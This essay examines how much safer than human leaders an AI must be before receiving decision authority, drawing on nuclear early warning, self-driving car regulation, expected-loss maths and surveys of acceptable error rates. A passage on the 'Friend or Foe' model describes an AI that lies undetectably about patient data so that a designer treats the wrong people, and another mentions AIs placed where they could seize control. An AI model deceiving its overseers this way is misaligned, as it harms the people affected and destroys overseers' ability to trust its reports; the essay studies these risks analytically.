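# How safe AI must be, compared with human leaders, before it is given authority

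## What it means to compare an AI with a human leader

An artificial intelligence (AI) system holds authority when its decisions take effect without anyone's real consent. People who work on the laws and institutions that govern AI disagree about how safe a system should be before it gets that authority. Some would let an AI take over a decision once it does less harm than the people now making it. Others want the AI to be several times safer than people, or want its risk to be below a fixed number. Still others want people to keep certain decisions however low the AI's error rate. The disagreement matters most for heads of state and military commanders, whose hardest decisions are rare, must be made quickly and can kill millions.

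A US president who learns that missiles may be on their way has little time to respond. A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from the sea close to the American coast perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress. A warning crew in Colorado has three minutes to judge whether the missile is real, as Ideastream Public Media (2017) reported in an interview with the former launch officer Bruce Blair. The president then confers with the defense secretary and senior officers, who can advise but cannot overrule. Some analysts estimate that this leaves the president less than ten minutes to take in the information, go through the options and choose. As Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, the president can also wait, "ride out" an attack and strike back with whatever forces survive, with catastrophic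 losses if the attack is real but less risk of responding to a false alarm.

Suppose an AI has judged thousands of recorded and simulated warnings and made fewer mistakes than the officers who took the same tests. Should its judgment replace the president's?

How an AI compares with a human leader depends heavily on which tasks the tests covered. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that US early-warning systems already detect and track launches semi-automatically, and people interpret the results. In 2024 the arms maker Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to tell missiles from other things. But Agahi points out that judging whether a launch is a genuine threat is a different task from detecting it, and takes political and military context that an AI may lack. An AI could detect launches better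 than every warning crew and still have no record in the president's job of deciding how to respond.

### Advice, approval and acting alone

The same AI could have different roles. It could advise the president that the warning is probably false, and the president would weigh that along with everything else. It could choose a response that takes effect only if the president approves. Or it could decide alone.

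Engineers often use finer distinctions. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) summarises a ten-step scale that starts with a person who makes and carries out every decision, and ends with a computer that acts by itself and informs people only if it decides to. Military buyers may want one product to cover several steps of such a scale. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, invited companies to build AI that fuses sensor data on space and missile threats. The call, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), specifies alerts for "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". "On the loop" usually means that the machine goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it, which lies between needing approval and acting alone. So software with the same capabilities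 can have more or less authority, depending on what its owner decides.

*You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) surveyed 448 software developers about how much they would let an AI do on its own. The median answer was that an AI may produce the work, but the work takes effect only after the developer explicitly approves it. About a quarter of the responses let the AI proceed without required approval. Code is a fairly forgiving case because a developer can usually undo a bad change.

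Approval can also be empty. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for designs in which a person signs off on a machine's work. A president with eight minutes to decide, no second source and a screen that reads "attack confirmed" has formally kept the decision, but in practice the machine has made it. Delegation therefore means letting an AI's decision take effect with no human approval or only nominal approval. This is a decision handoff, as distinct from a trust handoff, which puts AIs where they could seize control if they chose. Pure advice falls outside this definition, although *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) notes that it can indirectly degrade the decisions people make.

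### Errors and the harm they do

An error rate is the share of decisions that turn out wrong, and it combines very different mistakes. A false positive is acting on a threat that is not there, and a false negative is failing to act on a real one. In nuclear warning, a false positive could start a nuclear war. With a false negative, a country could lose some of the weapons and command posts it would have used to respond. That is terrible too, but a president who waits has not lost everything, because the country has the option of riding out the attack and responding afterward.

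Error rates are most misleading when real threats are rare. Suppose one warning in 1,000 is a real attack. A machine that always answers "false alarm", without looking at any data, has an error rate of 0.1 percent but will never detect an attack.

Expected loss repairs this by counting the harm. It is the probability of each error multiplied by the harm that error does, summed over all errors:

expected loss = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …

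Suppose a human errs in 2 of 100 decisions, with an average loss of 10 units (lives or dollars, for example) per error. The expected loss is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 units per decision. If an AI errs in 1 of 100 decisions, with an average loss of 50 units per error, its expected loss is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. The AI errs half as often but does two and a half times as much harm. To match the human's expected loss, it would have to err no more than once in 250 decisions. An AI could easily make fewer errors but do more harm in practice, for instance if it handled every routine false alarm correctly and failed only in a strange, tense situation where a wrong answer does the most damage.

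*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) bases its rule for delegation on the same quantity. Each decision in the model is whether to accept or reject a gamble. Accepting a gamble that loses and rejecting one that wins are both errors, and the loss from either is the amount at stake. Under the rule, a person should delegate when the AI's expected loss is no higher than their own.

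An error rate may be a poor guide to who should make a decision, as one example shows. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8. The average is 2, so she always opens it, and a third of the time she regrets it. Bob is better informed, because he sees one value that is not in the box. But his payoff differs from hers by +4 or −3, which are equally likely, so he sometimes opens the box when she would lose and sometimes leaves it shut when she would gain. Across the twelve possible cases, Bob is also wrong a third of the time. Alice's expected loss is 1.75 if Bob decides and 1.67 if she does, because one of Bob's mistakes is to miss the 8. She should therefore keep the decision, even though Bob knows more and is wrong no more often.

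The simple version of the rule assumes that the AI and the human leader face the same problems, but they might not. An AI is quicker and cheaper than a staff of officers, so the people in charge may use it more. If it causes half as much loss per decision as a human but makes three times as many decisions, it does more harm in total. Herrmann and colleagues allow for this by giving the AI its own mix of problems and by counting the gains from right decisions as well as the losses from wrong ones. They also prove that handing over *every* decision is rational only if the AI's values match the person's almost perfectly and the person trusts its beliefs completely. Handing over one kind of decision can make sense even if the AI's values differ somewhat from the person's. So a favourable comparison on missile warnings would be very little evidence of how the AI would compare in, for example,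 peace talks.

### Which human?

The comparison also requires choosing which humans to measure the AI against. Regulators of self-driving cars have had to make this choice explicitly. The UK Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, lists three standards that the country's law commissions put forward: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The department proposes the first, which is a higher standard than the average driver because the average includes distracted and drunk drivers. Some respondents wanted an even higher standard, but the department found no definition of one. UN News (2026) reported that new United Nations rules for automated driving also require a car to match or exceed a competent human driver.

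Other fields choose different comparison groups. To measure general intelligence in machines, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing them with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. That group seems reasonable for general ability, but hardly anyone would choose it as the comparison for launch decisions.

There are at least five plausible comparators for leaders. The table gives each an invented expected loss per decision and compares it with 0.15, the expected loss for an improved version of the AI above.

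| Comparator | What it includes | Expected loss | AI at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average leader | Typical performance, with the tired, ill and reckless counted in | 0.20 | Does better |
| Careful and competent leader | Someone attentive, sober and well briefed | 0.12 | Does worse |
| Best leader | The strongest judgment on record | 0.05 | Does worse |
| Institution with checks | An average leader plus advisers and procedures that prevent half the harm | 0.10 | Does worse |
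| Human assisted by AI | A leader who hears the AI's advice and can reject it | 0.08 if the leader catches some of its errors, 0.15 if the leader accepts everything | Does worse, or ties |

The AI is the same in every row. Whoever picks the comparator has, to a large extent, picked the verdict.

A comparison between an AI and a human leader can easily overlook the institution around the leader. American advisers cannot veto a president's launch order, but a warning has to pass through other people before it reaches the president, and any of them might stop a false one, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false. Institutions can also make people's decisions worse. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports estimates that human failure causes 50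 to 90 percent of accidents across safety-critical industries, but warns that the label "human error" often hides deeper faults in the system. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, involved both operator error and unclear signals on the control panel. An AI that replaced the operators but read the same signals would make some of the same errors.

A comparison between AI and people can set the best of one against the typical case of the other, as a US Air Force experiment did. In DASH 3, part of a 2025 series of tests, seven teams tried out software that drafts battle plans alongside American, British and Canadian officers. The best tools took under a minute, and 97 percent of their plans were workable, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were workable. Henley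 gives no figure for the typical tool or the best officer. In the previous round, AI tools produced ten plans in roughly eight seconds while a human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, but some of the AI's plans would not have worked (Breaking Defense, 2025). One officer in DASH 3 described some of the output as "80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests that the fairest comparison for the AI alone may be an officer who uses it. The share of workable plans is also only an error rate, so it doesn't measure how much harm the bad plans would have done.

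### What a clean record can show

Calculating expected loss requires a probability for every error, but the record often contains no catastrophic errors from which to estimate one. An AI that has passed every test has an observed failure rate of zero, but its true rate may be higher. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to doctors reading reports of surgery without complications.

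If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5 percent, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact solution, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. For 100 clean trials, the exact bound is 2.95 percent and the shortcut gives 3 percent.

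If the earlier AI, whose errors each cause a loss of 50, passes 300 trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. Its expected loss could then be as high as 0.5, compared with the human's 0.2. Lowering that upper bound to 0.2 would take 750 trials in total without a failure, or 750,000 if each error caused a loss of 50,000.

Even these numbers favor the AI. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers to ask, when a study reports no adverse effects, how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The rule also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real conditions, so a thousand variations on one simulated attack don't count as a thousand trials.

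The same calculation applies to human leaders. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If each of the 81 years since then counts as an independent trial, which is a crude assumption, the upper bound on the yearly risk of nuclear use under human leaders is still about 3.7 percent.

### Four standards

Four positions on when an AI may decide come up again and again:

- The parity standard lets an AI decide once its expected harm is below that of the humans it replaces, which in the first example means below 0.2 per decision.
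- The margin standard requires the AI to be safer than humans by a stated multiple, so that a factor of ten would move the bar to 0.02.
- The fixed-limit standard requires the AI's risk to fall below a set number, such as one catastrophic error in a million decisions, however well or badly humans perform.
- The human-control standard keeps some decisions with humans even if an AI would err less, as US policy does, according to Dumbacher, for the use of nuclear weapons.

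## The case for delegating once AI errs less than people

The parity standard rests on three premises: the people who make decisions now do harm, and that harm counts as much as a machine's would; delay lets the harm continue; and a lower expected loss under an AI would be a reason to switch to it.

Most of the detailed arguments are about cars, where the harm is easy to count. The US road safety regulator reported 39,254 traffic deaths in 2024, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, which treats the human driver as "the control group". Delay matters here as it does in medical trials, which researchers sometimes stop early because the treatment is clearly working and it would be wrong to keep giving the other patients a placebo. Jonathan Slotkin argued in the *New York Times* that the record of Waymo's robotaxis looks like such a trial, although CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous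 Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) argues that a far longer record is needed before anyone trusts the trend.

The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen applies the same reasoning to nearly every task. *Compare AI to Average Humans, Not the Best Human* proposes that an AI should take on a task once it outscores the average of the people who normally do it. Nielsen starts from a 93 percent reduction in injury claims for Waymo's cars, assumes that deaths would fall by the same share, and concludes that AI driving could save almost 40,000 American lives a year. The figure is rough, as Nielsen admits, and it assumes that every car in the country is self-driving.

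### What waiting costs

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, puts numbers on the second premise. It compares letting self-driving cars go on sale when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Its model accounts for how quickly people adopt the cars, how much driving grows, how safe the cars are at first, how fast they improve and whether owners can upgrade them. The model calculates what follows from a user's assumptions about these factors and doesn't predict the factors themselves, as Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*.

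RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures the researchers examined. In one, cars that are 10 percent safer than people go on sale in 2020. They improve to about 90 percent safer by 2035, and after 40 years they account for 80 percent of all miles. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect, which takes until 2040. Buyers then adopt them faster, reaching 80 percent of miles in 30 years, but by 2070 the cars have saved 580,000 lives, about 520,000 fewer than in the first future.

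Early release also saved more lives in nearly all of the other futures in the short term, and in every one in the long term, according to passages in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017). In the few short-term exceptions, waiting saved about as many lives as early release.

A central assumption is that cars improve through use, because more miles on more kinds of road give developers more to learn from. But in the two futures above, nearly perfect cars arrive only about five years sooner with early release. Much of the gain comes from people starting to switch 20 years sooner.

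An invented example separates these effects. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year, the first version of an AI causes 90 and a mature version causes 10. Suppose also that everyone switches to the AI on the day of release. The table shows deaths over 30 years.

| How the AI improves | Release the first version now | Wait for the mature version |
|---|---|---|
| The mature version takes 10 years with use, 20 without | 1,100 | 2,100 |
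| It takes 20 years either way | 1,900 | 2,100 |
| It takes 2 years either way | 460 | 480 |
| It takes 20 years, but nobody can replace a first version already in use | 2,700 | 2,100 |

If the AI learns nothing from use, early release still prevents more deaths than waiting, but the difference is 200 or 20 instead of 1,000. The third row resembles the rough tie in *The Enemy of Good*. It requires rapid improvement without wide deployment, which that report describes as implausible for cars. In the last row, the early version is permanent, and waiting saves 600 lives. So early release is worse only if something goes wrong besides slow learning.

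The safety estimate could be wrong. Suppose the first version actually causes 110 deaths a year, which is worse than people. Early release would still lead to fewer deaths in the first row (1,300 rather than 2,100), but to more in the second (2,300 rather than 2,100). Learning from use therefore gives some protection against misjudging the AI's safety.

This reasoning could also justify releasing cars that are *worse* than human drivers, which is more than most supporters of parity want. The blog post *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* considers such reasoning as a theoretical exercise, for a technology that "improves faster the more risk you take".

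Kalra and Groves do not endorse the parity standard. They suggest in their report that a "middle ground" may save the most lives, given what people expect of machines, and Kalra warned that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of a self-driving company at the time, and said that neither the spouse nor the company had influenced the work.

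### When the AI has different goals

Passengers and carmakers both want to avoid crashes, but an AI in government might be more accurate than a leader and still pursue somewhat different goals. The delegation model of Herrmann and colleagues therefore has three variables: accuracy, alignment (how closely the AI's goals match the person's) and reach (which problems and options the AI has access to).

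In the example of Alice and the box, Bob's extra information didn't make up for his different payoffs. Had he wanted exactly what Alice wants, his expected loss would have been 1.33, compared with her 1.67, and she should have let him decide. This would still hold if his payoffs differed slightly from hers. Bob opens the box if the two values he still considers possible average at least zero, and that average is 5.5, 1.5 or −1. Adding less than 1 to his payoff, or subtracting less than 1.5, leaves each average on the same side of zero, so he makes the same choices. But when his payoff is 4 higher than hers, he opens every box and makes no use of his information. When it is 3 lower, he leaves closed some boxes worth 3 or 8 to her. Better accuracy can therefore outweigh different values if the difference rarely changes a decision, or changes only decisions with little at stake.

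Reach can matter even if Bob is no wiser than Alice. In another example, the two have identical beliefs and goals, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to five, and the extra two contain only gains. Subtracting expected gains from expected losses gives Alice a score of −0.11 and Bob −1.57, where lower is better. Alice should delegate, and could benefit even after paying Bob a fee. Reach can also make things much worse. An AI that can respond to a cyberattack in milliseconds has good options that a cabinet lacks, but also more ways to start a war before anyone can meet.

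Handing over *every* decision requires a near-perfect match in beliefs and values, because a single disagreement is enough to rule it out. If Alice knew what Bob believes and wants and still ranked two options differently than he does, one of the decisions could be between those two, and Bob would pick the one she thinks is worse.

Decisions are easier to delegate when they cover a narrower range. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance of rain on days when it will certainly rain, and 40 percent on days when it certainly won't. Alice, who thinks the odds are even, has to decide whether to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. At any price, she does at least as well by letting the forecaster choose as by choosing without the forecast. If the ticket costs 90 cents and the forecast is 60 percent, the forecaster will refuse it, but Alice would want to buy it if she saw the forecast, because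 she knows that 60 percent means certain rain. She can gain from delegating the whole class of decisions even if she disagrees with the forecaster about some tickets. This is a good reason to give an AI authority over one area at a time.

All of this assumes that Alice can assign probabilities to the AI's possible goals. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who can't tell whether the AI's goal is to help or to do harm. Suppose 40 percent of patients need a risky treatment. Treating one of them gains a point, and treating anyone else loses a point. Without further information, the designer treats nobody and scores zero. The AI then gets data on a trait that 40 percent of patients have, and reports how the trait relates to the need for treatment. At best, the patients with the trait are exactly those who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the designer gains 0.4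 points per patient. At worst, the AI falsely reports that nobody with the trait needs treatment and two-thirds of the other patients do. This matches the known total of 40 percent, so the designer can't detect the lie, treats the 60 percent without the trait, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 points per patient.

The designer's main protection is to limit how many cases the AI can affect. For example, if only a quarter of patients need treatment and the AI's data separate out 1 percent of them, the AI can cause at most that 1 percent to be treated wrongly. A larger share increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm. I think this is a difficulty for the parity standard, because an AI's reports can match everything people already know and still be harmful in areas they know nothing about.

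### Believing an AI with a better record

Deciding when to let an AI act is closely related to deciding when to believe it. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks when people should accept an AI's judgment over a human expert's. Lange defines an epistemic authority as a source much better placed than you to find the truth in some domain, and which you correctly recognise as better placed. Some AI systems may qualify through reliability alone, whether or not they have beliefs.

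The argument for deferring to such a system rests on its track record. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70 correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 34 questions, and the AI will be right on 27 of those. Compared with deferring to the AI, a person who always trusts their own view loses 27 right answers and gains 7. Some philosophers conclude that you should replace your own reasons with the authority's verdict, because mixing the two only lowers your accuracy. The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarises Nick Bostrom's version of the argument, that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible.

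Lange raises three objections to full replacement and accepts all of them. An authority can miss something the user knows, and a strong record encourages users to assume the AI has already considered it. People can also keep deferring to an authority that has gone wrong, and an AI gives few of the usual warning signs, such as hesitation. Finally, a doctor who replaces their own reasoning with an unexplained output no longer understands the diagnosis.

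Lange's answer is to defer by default but to hold back in any of four situations:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the AI
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees
- the user has independent evidence that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

In the example above, these conditions are ways to find the 7 questions that the person gets right and the AI gets wrong. If the person used them and overruled the AI correctly on 5 questions and mistakenly on 2, the score would rise from 90 to 93.

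Deferring to AI works only if people can still tell when not to defer. Newer models display their reasoning, which may make this harder. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that visible reasoning makes people see a model as superior and defer to it more. Lange also thinks that few current systems qualify as authorities, though some medical imaging tools come close. The argument is about belief, so it supports taking an AI's advice more than letting it decide.

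### From drivers to heads of state

The first two premises of the parity argument apply to leaders at least as well as to drivers. If human leaders run a 1 percent risk of nuclear war each year, waiting 20 years for a better AI means accepting an 18 percent chance of war. Someone who insists on waiting should explain why that risk is acceptable.

The third premise is much harder to apply, because it requires knowing which decider has the lower expected loss. Drivers make huge numbers of similar decisions, and a crash is obvious within seconds. A president may face one serious nuclear alarm in a term, or none. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a person could learn whom to trust by delegating some decisions, keeping others and comparing the results. This worked in their preliminary simulations, but they note that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. An AI head of state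 would therefore get little of the learning that makes early release attractive for cars, and little of the protection that learning gives against a mistaken safety estimate. A nuclear war in the first year might also leave no later decades in which improvement could make up for the harm.

Supporters of parity can reasonably reply that human leaders don't get this practice either. New presidents take office without having handled a nuclear crisis, and an AI could at least rehearse thousands of simulated ones. But if nobody knows how well either would do, supporters haven't shown that the AI's expected loss is lower, so their argument gives no reason to switch. *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare* (Lange, 2026) ties the weight of an AI's output to its demonstrated reliability. By that standard, success in simulations should count only to the extent that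 the simulations resemble real crises.

Feedback on leaders' decisions is also slow and ambiguous. If a country strikes first because it expects an attack, no one can observe whether the attack would have come, and historians may still be arguing about it 50 years later.

Another problem is that people disagree about some goals. Almost everyone wants fewer crashes, but not everyone agrees on how to weigh a foreign civilian's life against a soldier's, or peace against territory. Suppose that in 1,000 crises an AI would launch 1 needless strike and miss 20 real attacks, while a human leader would launch 2 needless strikes and miss 5 attacks. The AI does less harm only if a needless strike is more than 15 times as bad as a missed attack, and data on accuracy can't settle whether a country should weigh it that heavily.

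Nielsen's comparison with the average available person also doesn't work well for leaders. It is most persuasive where the alternative to an AI doctor is no doctor, as in some remote villages. A head of state can consult some of the country's best experts as well as the AI.

The parity argument is more convincing for the parts of government that resemble driving. Processing benefit claims or positioning relief supplies before a storm involves many similar decisions, with results within weeks and fairly wide agreement about what counts as failure. Legislatures already delegate such work to agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their original goals. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that administrative law, which sets out what agencies may decide and how courts and legislatures control them, offers a model for delegating to AI. An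 agency could give an AI one class of benefit claims, compare the AI's errors with those of human caseworkers within a few months, and take the work back if the AI did worse.

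## The case for requiring AI to be much safer than people

An agency that compares an AI's errors with those of its caseworkers still has to decide how much better the AI must do to keep the work. Supporters of the margin standard want it to do much better, for four main reasons. First, nobody knows the AI's true error rate. Second, the AI will harm some people who would have been safe under human decisions. Third, those people didn't choose the risk. Fourth, the public may stop supporting the technology after one visible failure. The first reason is about how much harm the AI will do, while the second and third are about who suffers it. The fourth is about psychology, although losing public trust can also lead to harm.

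### Luck in testing

Suppose people err in 2 percent of cases, and an AI takes a test of 1,000 cases on which people would make about 20 errors. If the AI makes 19, this is weak evidence that it is safer, because an AI exactly as error-prone as people would do at least this well 47 percent of the time. A regulator who wants at most a 5 percent chance of approving such an AI should allow no more than 12 errors, which is 40 percent fewer than people would make. On a test of 10,000 cases, the limit would be 176 errors, or 12 percent fewer. The regulator should therefore require a large margin when there is little evidence, and can reduce it as evidence accumulates.

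Luck matters more when many companies apply. If 20 companies each submitted an AI as error-prone as people, about nine of the AIs would make 19 or fewer errors on the shorter test. If the limit were 12 errors, fewer than one would pass on average.

A supporter of parity can accept all of this, because a margin of this kind is just a careful way to check for parity. The AI could also be better than its score suggests, and a calculation of expected loss includes that possibility too. A margin that remains however much data arrives needs another reason, such as evidence that tests make AIs look safer than they are. That is a serious worry for an AI leader that has handled only simulated crises. Another possible reason is that an AI's errors may share a cause. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, an interview study in Sweden, two participants worried that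 systematic errors by an AI could be catastrophic, whereas one radiologist might miss a few cancers in a day.

### People who would otherwise have been safe

Suppose human decisions kill 100 people a year. An AI saves 60 of them but kills 10 others, so the total falls to 50. Those 10 people would have lived if humans had kept making the decisions. Making the AI safer overall may not reduce the number of new victims. If it saved 90 people and killed the same 10, it would be five times as safe as humans. A supporter of parity would reply that going back to human decisions would kill the people the AI saves, and that their lives matter as much even though nobody can name them.

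Part of the disagreement is over whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, describe an experiment in which participants chose between two vaccines. One had a 2 percent chance of failing. The other had a 1 percent chance of failing, but also a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm. Participants preferred the first, although in a group of 10,000 people the second would work for 100 more and harm one. Psychologists call this betrayal aversion, because the harm comes from something that people rely on for protection. The experiment can't show whether this aversion is a mistake, which regulators would have little reason to build into a standard, or a moral view that they should take seriously.

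Liu, Wang and Vincent explain in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* that people also find a risk less acceptable when the technology is new, hard to control or potentially catastrophic. Pedestrians can't refuse to share the road with self-driving cars, which is a good argument for protecting them more strictly than passengers, who can choose not to ride. The argument is weaker when the AI would replace a president, because most people don't choose the risk of a human president's mistakes either. American voters choose their president, but people in other countries have no vote and could also die in a nuclear war.

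### Backlash

About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2018. According to Shariff and colleagues, none of those deaths received nearly as much attention as one crash of an Uber self-driving car in Arizona. They also cite American Automobile Association polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 percent in October 2017 to 73 percent in April 2018.

The risk of public backlash is a harm-based reason to require more safety if backlash would delay a technology that saves lives. In the earlier example, human drivers cause 100 deaths a year and the first version of an AI causes 90. Releasing that version ten years before the mature one, which causes 10 deaths a year, saves 100 lives. But if a bad crash turns the public against the cars, so that the mature version arrives five years late, the delay leads to 450 more deaths. Unless early release also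 speeds up progress, it saves lives on average only if the chance of such a backlash is below 22 percent.

This justification for a safety margin depends on how people react, and their reactions can change. Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes of nervous passengers who quickly became comfortable once they were in a self-driving car, and then perhaps too trusting. A regulator could also reduce the backlash without requiring a margin, for example by not promising that the cars will prevent 90 percent of deaths.

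### How much safer people want machines to be

A common answer is that self-driving vehicles should be four to five times as safe as human drivers. The figure comes from *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), a survey of 499 people in China. The researchers inferred the multiple instead of asking people for one. They randomly assigned each person to consider either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. Everyone then rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, on a scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". The researchers worked out how the share of people who accepted a risk fell as the risk became more frequent, and compared the two groups. Half of those asked about human-driven vehicles accepted about 2.1 deaths per million people a year, while half of those asked about self-driving vehicles accepted only 0.5 per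 million.

Liu, Wang and Vincent found a similar result when they repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. The average ratio in South Korea was 5.5 for deaths and 4.0 for injuries, compared with 4.7 and 2.4 in China. They then told another 120 South Koreans about a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe as the average human driver. These people accepted its risk about as readily as a separate group accepted that of an ordinary taxi, but they reported more fear.

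These answers would be an odd safety target because, taken literally, they would rule out human driving as well. The actual death rate on China's roads was about 188 per million, roughly 90 times the rate that half of the respondents accepted from *human* drivers. Liu, Wang and Vincent warn that their model is not ready for regulators to apply.

Americans were also demanding in the three studies by Shariff and colleagues, partly because they rated their own driving highly. In the first, 1,745 people said how much safer than average a car would have to be before they would ride in it. Half of them considered a self-driving car and half a human driver. Only 11 percent would accept a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer than average. The median respondent thought accidents would fall by 66 percent if everyone drove as they did, and people who rated themselves more highly demanded a safer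 car. In the second, with 896 people, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 percent of US drivers.

The third study tested whether correcting this overconfidence would lower people's demands. The researchers told about half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants then rated themselves safer than 61 percent of drivers, compared with 73 percent among the others. They also became less demanding of human drivers, but they demanded about as much of self-driving cars as before. So overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, and some of the demand seems to come from a dislike of machines as drivers.

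Part of the demand for much safer cars is also sensible, because careful drivers benefit only if the car is well above average in safety. Someone who really does crash half as often as the average driver would raise their own risk by 80 percent if they switched to a car that is 10 percent safer than average.

Medical staff also want AI to be safer than people, but estimates of how much safer vary a lot. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a Copenhagen hospital where an AI that diagnoses arthritis from knee X-rays misdiagnosed its first patient. The researchers then asked colleagues at a morning conference what error rates they would accept from people and from AI on this task. The 44 staff who answered, some of them secretaries and administrators, accepted an average of 11.3 percent from people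 and 6.8 percent from AI, or about 1.7 times as many errors from people. In earlier tests against experts, the AI had been wrong 13 percent of the time and people 10 to 14 percent, so the staff wanted a lower error rate than either had achieved.

More recent surveys suggest that the demand persists but varies with how the AI is used. Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists, about 16 percent of those they invited. For help with diagnosis, 52 percent wanted an AI to be at least as accurate as the best dermatologist, down from 63 percent in a survey published in 2021. Only 38 percent wanted this of an AI that helps non-specialists screen for melanoma. Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, reports a December 2024 survey of 1,000 people in the UK. Some 37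 percent said they would use a self-driving car that was as safe as a competent and careful driver, 57 percent would use a slightly safer one, and about three in four would use a much safer one.

One result points the other way. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, asked people connected with a British eye charity to rank different ways of reading eye scans. The options varied in error rate, speed, whether a person or an AI read the scan first, and who, if anyone, checked it. Among the 181 people who finished, the error rate and the presence of a checker each accounted for about a third of the weight in their choices. Whether the first reader was a person or an AI accounted for 11 percent, and respondents showed no clear preference between them. They were volunteers, and about half of those who started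 didn't finish, so they may be unusually open to AI. The method probably matters too, because people who name an acceptable error rate in the abstract can ask for a very low one without giving anything up, whereas ranking real options forces them to make trade-offs.

### The comparator in law

Lawmakers have set lower bars than many of these respondents wanted. In 2017 a German ethics commission called for a "positive risk balance", meaning that self-driving cars should do less harm than human drivers. Shariff and colleagues note that its guidelines required the cars to be *demonstrably* safer. Manufacturers would therefore have to prove that their cars are safer than human drivers, but not by any set amount.

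The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for roads to be safer with the cars than without them. British law already judges human drivers by the "careful and competent" standard, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The Act allows a higher standard, but the Department has not set one because it lacks a definition and because rules stricter than the UN's would probably delay cars that could save lives. The Department also rejects a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions, because British trials are too small to show whether a car meets it. Officials would instead look mainly at how the car drives, such as whether it anticipates hazards and behaves predictably. The consultation on these principles closed on 9 September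 2026, according to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, by the law firm CMS.

The United Nations rules use almost the same comparator, and the UN's forum on vehicle standards adopted them on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a manufacturer must also show that its system poses no unreasonable risk. It does this partly through a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence. The British consultation expected the rules to take effect in early 2027.

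Comparing AI with a better leader has much the same effect as adding a safety margin. In the first section's table, the average leader had an expected loss of 0.20 and the careful and competent leader 0.12, so an AI that matches the careful and competent leader is about 1.7 times as safe as the average leader. But a regulator who sets the standard this way doesn't have to specify the size of the margin.

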